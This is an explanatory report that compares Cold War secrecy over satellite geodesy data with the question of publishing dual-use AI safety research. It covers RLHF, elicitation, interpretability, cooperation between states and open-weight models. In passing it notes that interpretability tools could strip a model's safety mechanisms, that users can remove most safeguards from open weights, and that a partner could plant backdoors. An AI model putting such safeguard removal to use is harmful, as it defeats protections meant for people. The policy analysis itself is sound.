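GPS put the World Geodetic System into general use. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver that picks up four satellites can calculate its own three coordinates and its clock error. The satellites' positions are in WGS coordinates, so the receiver's are too. GPS first used WGS 72 and later switched to WGS 84.

GPS began as a military system. *Secret Clocks* (Kaiser, 2026) describes how Air Force helicopters with GPS receivers led Army helicopters to Iraqi radar stations at the start of the 1991 Gulf War. It also recounts a dispute over secrecy during the development of GPS. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, a clock in a GPS orbit gains about 38 millionths of a second a day compared with one on the ground. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in that time, so the designers had to correct for the gain.

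From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, physicists outside the GPS project argued with its advisers about how to make the corrections. The outsiders complained that officials and contractors withheld information they needed. Experts who worked with the Air Force replied that their critics had little engineering experience and that their objections did not matter in practice. The ANNA witnesses had said in 1962 that open data let outsiders catch mistakes. The GPS dispute shows that secrecy can also keep outsiders who suspect a mistake from finding out whether they are right.

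The finer gravity data came out more slowly than the coordinates. In the second edition of its WGS 84 report, dated June 1992, the Defense Mapping Agency announced that it had declassified the gravity coefficients above degree 18 and the matching geoid map. If Vetter's date of late 1993 is right, some of the department's other detailed models may have taken another year to reach the public. One supplement to the report remained classified.

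The agency's successor, NIMA, replaced the gravity model with EGM96, which it had developed openly with NASA and Ohio State University. The new model extended to degree 360, twice the degree of the one the department had kept from the public ten years earlier.

WGS 84 is still the reference system of the US military and of GPS, and billions of people use it through their phones. Decker expected it to help countries settle disputes over their sea boundaries, which are hard to draw when each side's charts use a different datum. Scientists who measure the drift of the continents instead use the International Terrestrial Reference Frame, which international organisations maintain openly. In 2000, Cloud considered it more accurate than the military's system.

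## What the Soviet Union knew, hid and could learn from Western publications

The Defense Department kept the finer parts of the World Geodetic System secret largely to deny them to the Soviet Union. But by 1957 Soviet geodesists had a good value for the Earth's flattening and a very large store of gravity readings from their own territory. They lacked an accurate connection between their survey and North America's, and Western publications could help them most with that.

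### The Krasovsky ellipsoid and the 1942 datum

The tsarist government left an obsolete survey network that covered about a tenth of the country. Soviet surveyors began again in about 1923, and by 1936, according to the CIA's report of April 1957, their triangulation reached from the western border to the eastern one. They had computed it on Bessel's ellipsoid of 1841, whose equatorial radius is about 850 metres smaller than that of the ellipsoid they later adopted. This difference of one part in 7,500 hardly matters in a small country, but it adds up to about 860 metres over 6,500 kilometres, roughly the distance from Leningrad to Vladivostok. In its annex of about 1960, the CIA wrote that the Soviets had found errors of some 900 metres, and attributed them to both the ellipsoid and the usual Western method of calculation.

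Surveyors reduce measured distances to sea level, or the geoid. In the Western method, they then laid these distances out on the ellipsoid as if the two surfaces were the same. If the geoid is 50 metres above the ellipsoid, this makes every distance too long by about one part in 127,000, nearly as much as the error of the triangulation. Soviet geodesists instead projected each point onto the ellipsoid along a perpendicular. To do this they had to know the height of the geoid, which required gravity readings from the whole country.

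In 1940 A. A. Izotov derived a new ellipsoid from the research of his colleague Feodosy Krasovsky, the leading Soviet geodesist, according to *Geodesy, Statistics* (Krasovsky and Sheynin 2012), a volume of translated papers with commentary. Surveyors recalculated the network between 1942 and 1945. The calculated positions of points shifted by up to 2,500 feet (760 metres) in latitude in the western Soviet Union, and by up to 3,000 feet in Siberia. The government adopted the ellipsoid in 1946. The datum used for the network is named after the Pulkovo observatory near Leningrad. Its entry in a modern register of coordinate systems, *Pulkovo 1942*, still gives its coverage as all fifteen former Soviet republics.

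The ellipsoid's flattening of 1/298.3 is so close to the modern 1/298.257 that it misplaces each pole by only about 3 metres. In a gravity model, it makes *J*₂ wrong by 0.03 per cent. Scaling Vetter's figure for the equatorial bulge suggests this would cause a miss of about 6 metres at a range of 6,000 kilometres, compared with 180 metres for the old Western value of 1/297. Soviet missile designers may not have taken their gravity model from the surveyors' ellipsoid, but a good value for the flattening was available to them twelve years before Vanguard 1 flew, and Western satellite results later gave them an independent check on it.

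### Gravity readings that went one way

In 1932 the Soviet Union began a gravity survey of its whole territory, with at least one reading for every 1,000 square kilometres. Surveyors had taken more than 10,000 readings by 1938 and 15,000 by 1947. The government also required oil and mineral prospectors to make their readings fit the national network, and one authority cited by the CIA put the number of these readings in the hundreds of thousands. The best Soviet catalogue the Americans had was an unofficial one from 1935, with 6,000 points.

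Soviet geodesists collected other countries' gravity readings, and by 1951 their foreign catalogue held more than 25,000. Stokes's method needs dense readings around the launch site and sparser ones from the rest of the world. The Soviets could take the dense readings themselves, and foreign scientists had published many of the others. The CIA thought the Soviet Union was somewhat more likely to win the race to survey the world's gravity.

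When the Soviet Union declassified other Arctic measurements but not gravity, its representatives said that gravity data were strategic and that the US Air Force was known to want them. The Air Force did want the data, and was paying for Heiskanen's work at Ohio State. In 1956 the Soviet representatives also pointed out that the United States had not published the gravity readings from its submarines.

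The CIA's *Trip Report of (Sanitized) 1957* (1957) describes how Soviet geodesists behaved at the international assembly in Toronto that September. They held long professional conversations only through an official interpreter, whose poor grasp of the subject seemed deliberate. When asked about Soviet triangulation, they requested time and three days later answered with a detailed criticism of the European Datum. Yuri Bulanzhe, a leading gravity specialist, had earlier given the head of the international gravity commission a catalogue of pre-war readings. The recipient took this as a sign that Soviet policy had changed, although the data were old and already available. The CIA's observer complained that Western scientists would not press the Soviets to share.

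According to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Geodesy Through 1967* (1957), some Soviet geodesists wanted to exchange gravity data, but the political authorities would not allow it. Yet Lenin's 1919 decree, which founded the Soviet geodetic service, had required it to keep in contact with foreign geodetic institutions. Krasovsky and Sheynin note that a Soviet author who quoted the decree in 1979 left that clause out.

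### False maps and true ones

In September 1988 Viktor Yashchenko, the Soviet Union's chief cartographer, admitted that his agency had falsified its public maps for fifty years. The Los Angeles Times' *Moscow to Place Nation on Right Road After Faking Maps* reported that Stalin had ordered the distortions in the late 1930s, expecting a German invasion. During the Cold War, map-makers extended them to mislead bomber pilots. They moved roads, rivers and cities, left out some towns, and varied the scale so that nobody could measure distances reliably. Anyone who disclosed information from the accurate maps risked up to eight years in prison.

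Soviet publishers had to make large-scale public maps by enlarging a map of the whole country at 1:2,500,000, according to the Russian cartographer Alexey Postnikov, cited in GeoGarage (2015). On that map a millimetre represents 2.5 kilometres. Secret maps could also hide sites from the officers who used them. Baltic Worlds (2010) compared a classified 1:50,000 General Staff sheet from 1975 with a satellite picture and showed that the sheet left out the Lociki air base in Latvia and the settlement around it.

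The Soviet General Staff had good maps of the United States. Soviet military cartographers mapped the world at seven scales, and according to National Geographic (2017), their plans of foreign cities showed transit stops and the outline of the Pentagon. Much of the information was sold openly. In April 1957 the CIA wrote that geodetic catalogues and large-scale maps of nearly every country outside the Soviet bloc were freely available, and called this a significant contribution to Soviet capabilities.

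Soviet planners therefore lacked only the tie between the two datums, while American planners had the harder problem because they also had to find the Soviet bases.

The distortions protected Soviet bases only until someone could photograph the bases from above. They were also less effective because older maps still existed. In the 1960s Theodore Shabad, the editor of the journal *Soviet Geography*, compared new Soviet atlases with earlier maps and found cities and rivers shifted by as much as 200 miles. By 1988 the only accurate street guide to Moscow available to the public was published by the CIA, and Yashchenko said that satellites had made the "universal mania for secrecy" senseless.

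### What Soviet scientists published about satellites

In 1956 the Soviet government told the Academy of Sciences to set up a network of stations for observing satellites. *Искусственные спутники Земли* ("Artificial Earth Satellites"), a history by the Russian astronomers Rykhlova and Klyuykov (2019), reports that 66 stations in the Soviet Union were ready by 1 October 1957, three days before the launch of Sputnik 1. Several dozen more were outside the country. Observatory telescopes could not turn fast enough to follow a satellite, so observers used small wide-angle telescopes with lenses 5 centimetres across.

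Two weeks after the launch, the CIA predicted that the Soviets would use satellites for geodesy but would have difficulty doing it alone. To find an orbit precisely, they needed observations from all over the world, and the CIA assumed that all their stations would be in the Soviet bloc. They would have to get the rest from abroad, chiefly from the United States.

By the early 1970s Soviet scientists were publishing a good deal about satellite geodesy. *Soviet Satellite Geodesy* (Hibben and Rowell, 1974), a survey sponsored by the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, found about 1,100 relevant publications, most of them from 1966 to 1972. They covered cameras, lasers, orbit computation, and methods of combining gravity readings with satellite data.

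Soviet publications left out information that a foreign targeter would have looked for. Soviet authorities had never released a complete catalogue of satellite stations and their positions. They classified some papers, held back some patents for years, and limited other publications by banning foreign sales or printing very few copies. Hibben and Rowell found some of the missing station sites in East German and Dutch journals, and details of one triangulation project in Polish ones. They also warned that Soviet authors often gave conflicting figures for the same instrument, and attributed this to careless editing.

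American intelligence gained from what the Soviets did release. A US estimate of Soviet geophysics for 1962 to 1970, which the CIA later released, took much of its scientific data from Soviet contributions to the International Geophysical Year.

### Sfera and the later geodetic satellites

In 1965 a Soviet design bureau began work on Sfera, a geodetic satellite for the Ministry of Defence. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Sfera geodesic satellite*, it carried a flashing light and a radio transmitter for Doppler tracking, much as ANNA had. Three or four military observatories simultaneously photographed each flash against the stars, and could fix the relative positions of distant points to within 25 to 30 metres.

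The first Sfera satellite flew on 20 February 1968 under the name Kosmos-203, more than five years after ANNA 1B. Its Doppler system measured speed to within 10 centimetres a second, while ANNA's designers had expected to measure it to within one or two. Technical faults held up the programme until 1972, and the military declared the system operational in 1973. The Soviet Union launched 18 Sfera satellites, the last in December 1978.

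Photographs of the flashes could strengthen the survey of Soviet territory but could not link it to America. A satellite 1,200 kilometres up is above the horizon only for places within about 3,600 kilometres of the point beneath it, so cameras in Moscow and New York, 7,500 kilometres apart, could not have photographed the same flash. To connect the continents, Soviet geodesists had to rely on the satellite's calculated orbit, as ANNA's planners did for Australia. This required a gravity model, which they used Sfera to improve. Glushkov (2016) lists sets of Earth parameters that the armed forces' Topographic Service derived in 1975, 1977, 1985 and 1990, each with an ellipsoid, station coordinates and a gravity field. These were the Soviet counterpart of the World Geodetic System, and the military also used them for its navigation satellites.

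Zak's *Second-generation geodetic system* records that a heavier satellite, Musson, first flew in September 1981. The complete system, Geo-IK, went into use in 1985. According to Rykhlova and Klyuykov, it was meant to determine positions relative to the Earth's centre to within 2 metres and geoid heights to within 2.5 metres on average, close to the accuracy Decker claimed for WGS 84. Its results did not appear in an openly published book until 1996, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

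Accounts of these satellites describe their military purpose in general terms. RussianSpaceWeb links Sfera to the accurate maps that planners needed for global strikes, and reports that they used its Doppler data to calculate the positions of ground targets. None of these accounts gives a Soviet missile's accuracy before and after the new data, so they can't be used to calculate what the satellites contributed.

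### What the Soviets demonstrably used

American intelligence officers recorded that Soviet geodesists collected Western gravity readings, and that the Soviet delegates in Toronto knew the European triangulation in detail. The CIA's observer thought they could have learned this only by comparing the European Datum with Soviet surveys in Germany. Soviet observers also used American satellites. Hibben and Rowell list data from observations of the balloon satellite Echo 1 in 1961 and 1963. Rykhlova and Klyuykov write that from 1978 Soviet scientists tracked the US Navy's Transit satellites to place their research stations in one coordinate system.

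The idea that any of this improved the aim of Soviet missiles is an inference, though a reasonable one. The CIA was puzzled by a Soviet drive for geodetic precision "verging on the obsessive", but admitted in 1957 that it could not yet say missile guidance was the reason. Most of the evidence for the 1950s comes from American officials who were looking for a threat, and Soviet targeting files are not open. No public record shows when Soviet missile planners first included the Earth's pear shape in their calculations, or whether they took it from a Western journal or from their own tracking.

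The most useful Western publication for a Soviet targeter was probably the Defense Department's set of three shifts from the North American Datum to its world system. A planner who had used Sfera to determine his launch sites' positions relative to the Earth's centre could apply the three shifts to any position on an American map.

### What secrecy could have delayed

These are rough estimates of how much later the Soviet Union would have gained each piece of knowledge if the United States and its allies had published no satellite geodesy.

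| Knowledge | How the Soviets could have obtained it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening | Krasovsky's ellipsoid, or sightings of Sputnik 2 | none |
| Pear shape (*J*₃) | tracking a high satellite for about a year | one or two years |
| Gravity changes with longitude | their own satellites and stations abroad | up to ten years |
| Tie to the North American Datum within 30 metres | their own satellites and one station near the United States | six to eleven years at most |

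Buchar's sightings, made inside the Soviet bloc, had already made it impossible to keep the Earth's flattening secret. Detecting the pear shape took longer but required no special equipment. The pear shape moved Vanguard 1's perigee by 3.6 kilometres either way, or a fifth of a degree as seen from 1,000 kilometres, and anyone with a suitable receiver could follow the satellite's radio signal.

The last two estimates come from comparing dates. APL published its gravity model to degree 8 in 1965, and the first Soviet set of Earth parameters that Glushkov lists dates from 1975. Whipple claimed in 1962 to have fixed his cameras' positions to within about 30 metres. The first Sfera satellite flew in 1968, and the system was operational in 1973. These gaps probably overstate the delay, because Soviet geodesists who could read Western results had less reason to hurry. If the West had published nothing,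 the Ministry of Defence might have ordered Sfera sooner.

Once the Soviet Union had its own satellites, it could have linked the American and Soviet datums through a single station. Cuba's academy of sciences took part in Soviet-led satellite observations, and Cuba is about 150 kilometres from Florida. Geodesists who knew the position of one Cuban station on both datums could have calculated the three shifts between the datums. There is no record of whether anyone did so.

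A delay of several years would have made little difference to the first Soviet ICBMs. In April 1957 the CIA thought that the Soviets might reduce their intercontinental error from 1,000 feet to about 500 by 1965 if they observed the 1958 eclipse from South America as well as the Pacific and the West shared all its results. For a missile with a CEP of 10,000 feet, roughly what the CIA assumed, that would reduce the total error by the US Air Force's rule only from 10,050 feet to 10,012. With a CEP of 1,500 feet, which American missiles reached in the 1970s, the same improvement would reduce it from 1,800 feet to 1,580. If Soviet missiles improved no faster, Sfera was already in service by the time the difference mattered.

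## Publishing AI safety research that also has military or competitive uses

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety face a choice much like the one the Pentagon faced over geodetic data in 1962. They try to make AI systems reliable and keep them under human control, and they publish much of what they find. Some of those findings would also help a rival company build a better product or an army build a better weapon.

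A dual-use AI safety finding is a result of research to make AI safer that other people can use to make a system more capable or to do harm. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes part of the problem as "capability externalities", which are gains in a system's performance that come as a side effect of work on its safety.

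### Findings with more than one use

Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models, the AI systems that write text. People compare pairs of answers from the model and pick the better one. A second program learns to give each answer a score, *r*, that predicts their choices, usually with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

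Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises an answer's chance to 88 per cent. Developers then adjust the model until it writes answers with higher scores. The formula works for any preference, so the same method can make a model safer if raters favour harmless answers, or better at programming if they favour working code. Any company with a model, some raters and enough computing power can use RLHF for either purpose.

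Elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance, is easier to copy. Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities need it because a test that understates a model's ability gives false reassurance. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' results on many tasks and which developers now build into some of their products. A competitor can use the same instruction to get better work from a model it already has. The tests can also help people who want a model with a dangerous skill, because a numerical score for that skill gives them something to train towards.

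Interpretability researchers study which parts of a model's internal calculations produce which behaviour. A review from February 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, lists diagnosing failures of RLHF as one use of this work. A company could presumably use the same diagnosis to fix faults that annoy its customers. The review also warns that people could use the tools to remove a model's safety mechanisms. An earlier review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), raises the concern that the work may serve corporate interests at the expense of safety, because company research teams have so much influence on the field. But it also notes that few interpretability tools had yet been used to make leading systems safer, so in early 2025 the worry was mostly about the future.

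*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, reports that developers use AI to automate major parts of safety work and oversight inside their companies. A system that can design, run and check experiments on making a model safer could probably do the same for experiments on making it more powerful, because both involve writing code, training models and reading results. The company that owned the system would benefit first, and its competitors would follow if it published the method. This is an inference from what the two kinds of research have in common, not a measured effect. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary software for safety research, but add that one more package may make little difference when so much AI software already exists.

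The clearest military use is finding software flaws. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that new models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Finding such a flaw allows a software company to repair it or an intelligence service to break in through it.

### What rival states could share

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of safety research the United States and China, or other rivals, could do together without much danger. They looked for four risks. Joint research might make the most advanced AI systems everywhere more capable, help the rival more than one's own side, or expose other national secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid. A partner might also use its access to do damage, for instance by hiding a "backdoor" in shared software so it can get in later.

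| Area of research | What it covers | Main concerns | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | checking a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used | inspectors see sensitive equipment, or a partner hides a way to cheat | may be well suited |
| Protocols | agreed procedures, such as how to report an incident | states bend the standards to their own interests | may be well suited |
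| Infrastructure | shared computers and software | a partner reuses them to build more capable or harmful systems | more difficult |
| Evaluations | tests of what a model can do | elicitation methods or security information leak | more difficult |

Verification does well because it can be limited to facts that both sides have already declared. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others observe their territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. To guard against backdoors, they suggest developing the verification tools in the open and paying people who find weaknesses.

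Protocols carry little risk because they mostly contain common knowledge. For the same reason, sharing them may not achieve much. Bucknall and colleagues deliberately left the benefits of each area to later research, so their ranking shows where cooperation would be least dangerous, not necessarily where it is most needed.

They also give a Cold War example. In the early 1960s, around the time the Pentagon was classifying Project ANNA, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Americans were safer if Soviet warheads had these locks, but not if Soviet missiles had better coordinates. The effect of a rival using the knowledge exactly as intended therefore matters.

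*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, uses a different criterion. It seeks "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. Its model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but cooperate on safety information and standards. Its examples include verification, risk-management standards and some evaluations. The 2026 edition words the criterion more cautiously, as work on which developers have "minimal downside risks in collaborating", and makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

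Both editions justify sharing with the claim that no company or country benefits when AI incidents occur. That is convincing for accidents in commercial products, since a plane crash can put passengers off flying with any airline. It is less convincing for military systems, because a government might be content for its rival's weapons to be unreliable.

The two governments have gone less far than the researchers. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a channel with China for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. China confirmed both the next day but called the talks an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two announcements, which otherwise match closely. In both, the stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither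 quoted passage includes a rule for deciding which research the countries may share.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific before Trump met President Xi again in Shenzhen in November. He said in a speech that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Under the scheme of Bucknall and colleagues, the incident channel is one of the safer protocols, while testing could involve elicitation and other sensitive methods. The risk will depend largely on whether officials exchange general procedures or the tests themselves.

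After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower agreement, on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The new understanding, however, appeared in none of the written statements from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

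### Open publication, staged release and secrecy

Supporters of openness tend to treat safety as something that benefits everybody. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a 2024 statement in which leading scientists from China and the West called for an international body to bring together national safety authorities. Countries would have to register advanced models, disclose information about them and agree on tripwires, or warning signs that would trigger action. None of these measures would require researchers to publish every finding. The 2026 Singapore Consensus also favours sharing much of what safety researchers learn, on the grounds that the parties would give up little or no competitive advantage by doing so.

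A related argument concerns open-weight models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes one side as warning of "extreme risks" from misuse and the other as citing benefits for research, security and national competitiveness. An American who supports open models for the sake of competitiveness wants other countries to use American technology, which is a different aim from making AI safe.

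Staged release is a middle course between full publication and secrecy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes standards for the field under which a project can withhold some of its code or data and still count as transparent. The researchers must state what they are withholding and why, how they will limit the harm, who can get access, and when they will reconsider. The February 2026 interpretability review also calls for norms of responsible disclosure. The arrangement between NASA and the Defense Department after Project ANNA was looser because the department alone decided what to withhold.

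Many people in the safety debate want to keep some information secret, but few want total secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues, who support cooperation, write that the measures each company takes to protect its weights must stay confidential. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would stop much of the research. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they doubt that a joint international laboratory would keep refusing dangerous projects for decades while its scientists promised wealth and a cure for cancer. They cite the operators at Chernobyl, who went ahead with a disastrous safety test after three earlier attempts had been called off. They admit that they are less sure of their views on institutions than of their views on machines. Secrecy would not answer their objection, because a secret laboratory can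 approve a dangerous project as easily as an open laboratory can.

### The nearest precedent in the AI literature

Writers on AI governance do not seem to have used the history of satellite geodesy, so the comparison below is this report's own. The closest work is *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026), which compares today's restrictions on AI with Selective Availability, the Pentagon policy that made civilian GPS less accurate until May 2000.

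The satellites broadcast slightly wrong times and orbits, which authorised receivers could correct. Civilian positions were accurate to about 101 metres, compared with 16 for the military. But two receivers near each other suffer almost the same error, so a receiver at a surveyed point could measure it and broadcast a correction to others nearby. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration awarded a $475 million contract for a national system of this kind, while another part of the government was still adding the errors. The encryption of the military's own signal remained much more effective.

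Porteous and Kaplan conclude that a restriction can be useful while a technology is new, because it gives a government time to prepare better defences. For the longer term, they prefer refusing service to particular users over weakening it for everyone. They also list reasons for caution. The American government built and controlled GPS, whereas more than a dozen AI developers around the world are not far behind the leaders. When the US Commerce Department suddenly imposed export controls on Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, other companies were unaffected, and the department lifted the controls after 19 days.

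GPS is a good comparison for an AI model that people use through a company's computers, because its operator can change the service at any time. Geodesy is a better comparison for a published finding, because nobody can control a gravity coefficient once it has appeared in a journal.

### Whether a rival could find it independently

Secrecy could not have kept the Earth's flattening from Soviet surveyors, but it might have delayed an accurate tie to the North American Datum by up to eleven years. In AI the delays are probably shorter. The 2026 Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, depending on the ability. This gap is between finished models and doesn't measure how long a rival would need to rediscover a particular finding, but it suggests that few general methods would stay secret for long. Like the Soviet delays, the gap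 may be misleading because it comes from a period when researchers publish a great deal. American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than those from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, so a discovery that looks independent may have come partly from shared work.

Geodesists everywhere were also measuring the same planet, so anyone with a suitable satellite could check *J*₃. An interpretability finding may be true of only one company's model, in which case outsiders would find it hard to reproduce without the weights but would also have less use for it. RLHF and elicitation methods, however, work on other people's models too.

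### How close it is to a usable capability

The biggest difference between AI and geodesy is how quickly people can use a result. The Earth's pear shape had been public for about fifteen years before American missiles were accurate enough for it to matter. A government that wanted to use it needed rockets, guidance systems and test flights. An AI finding is often software or a set of instructions, which anyone with a suitable model can copy and use the same day. The prompt "Think step by step" is an extreme case, since the whole method is four words long.

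Other findings take more work to apply. RLHF needs raters and computing power, and interpretability tools need skilled people to interpret the results. A method for verifying how much computing power a developer has used would hardly help anyone build a model. A general rule for publishing "safety research" would treat all of these alike, although some findings can be used within minutes of publication and others take years.

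Secrets in AI are harder to keep for long than those in geodesy were, but each month of secrecy may matter more because AI advances so quickly. A year's delay to Soviet geodesy meant little if the missiles that needed the data were a decade away. Porteous and Kaplan write that AI models become more capable practically every month, so even a few months could matter to a company or an army that is trying to stay ahead.

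### Which other secrets a user still needs

An American planner with a perfect gravity model still had to know where the Soviet missile bases were, and the government kept those locations secret. Someone who wants to use a published AI method may likewise need model weights, training data, advanced chips and experienced staff. The United States restricts China's access to the best chips, although it licenses some sales, such as those of Nvidia's H200, according to VOA.

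An open-weight release removes one of these obstacles for everyone, because nobody has to ask a company for access to the model. If a safety researcher publishes a better elicitation method, people can try it on a downloaded copy. The US government never gave away an equivalent, such as a working missile that lacked only a gravity model.

Some models may contain part of the information that a military user would otherwise have to collect. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper about the military use of commercial AI, describes links between the personal data in such models and automated lists of targets. It argues that controls on the spread of military AI are infeasible as long as developers cannot or will not remove these data. This may be too sweeping, because an army also needs current intelligence and weapons, which governments can still protect. But the paper shows that keeping target information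 separate from the general tool, as the United States did with geodesy, is harder when the tool was trained on billions of people's data.

### Who gains most

The published shifts between datums were more useful to Soviet targeters than to American ones. In AI, a published method saves a follower the work of finding it, but a leader may be able to use it on a larger scale. Suppose a safety technique also cuts the cost of training by 20 per cent. A company that spends $1 billion on training saves $200 million, and one that spends $10 million saves $2 million. The smaller company might still value the technique more if it could not have discovered it alone. This is why Bucknall and colleagues separate a general advance from one that favours a rival, and why the effect of publishing can differ from one finding to the next.

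Only the few governments with long-range missiles could make military use of *J*₃, but a criminal with an ordinary computer can apply a published AI method to a small open-weight model. This threat gives the United States and China a reason to cooperate that they would not have if each worried only about the other. The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls the misuse of such models a shared international concern.

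### Whether anyone can take it back

The operators of the ANNA satellite could turn off its flashing light, but nobody could withdraw *J*₃ once *Science* had published it. A company that runs a model on its own computers has control like that of ANNA's operators, since it can turn a user away or change the model quickly. Nobody can recall published papers or model weights. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes the risks of open-weight models as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" and notes that users can remove most safeguards fairly easily. At present, the safeguard that users find hardest to remove is careful filtering of the training data, which a developer has to do before training the model.

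The best argument for staged release is that publication is irreversible. A researcher who withholds a method can still publish it later, as the Defense Mapping Agency eventually did with its finer gravity coefficients. During the delay, however, other developers cannot use the safety method, and outsiders cannot check it for mistakes.

Publication cannot be undone in either field, but this is less serious in AI than it was in geodesy, for two reasons. First, many AI findings lose their value when a new model replaces the one they describe, whereas the Earth has kept the same shape for every later generation of missiles. Second, people can defend themselves against some findings. A software company that learns of a flaw can fix it before anyone publishes the details, which then help an attacker only against users who have not installed the fix. The owner of a missile silo could not move the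 silo or change the gravity along an incoming warhead's path.
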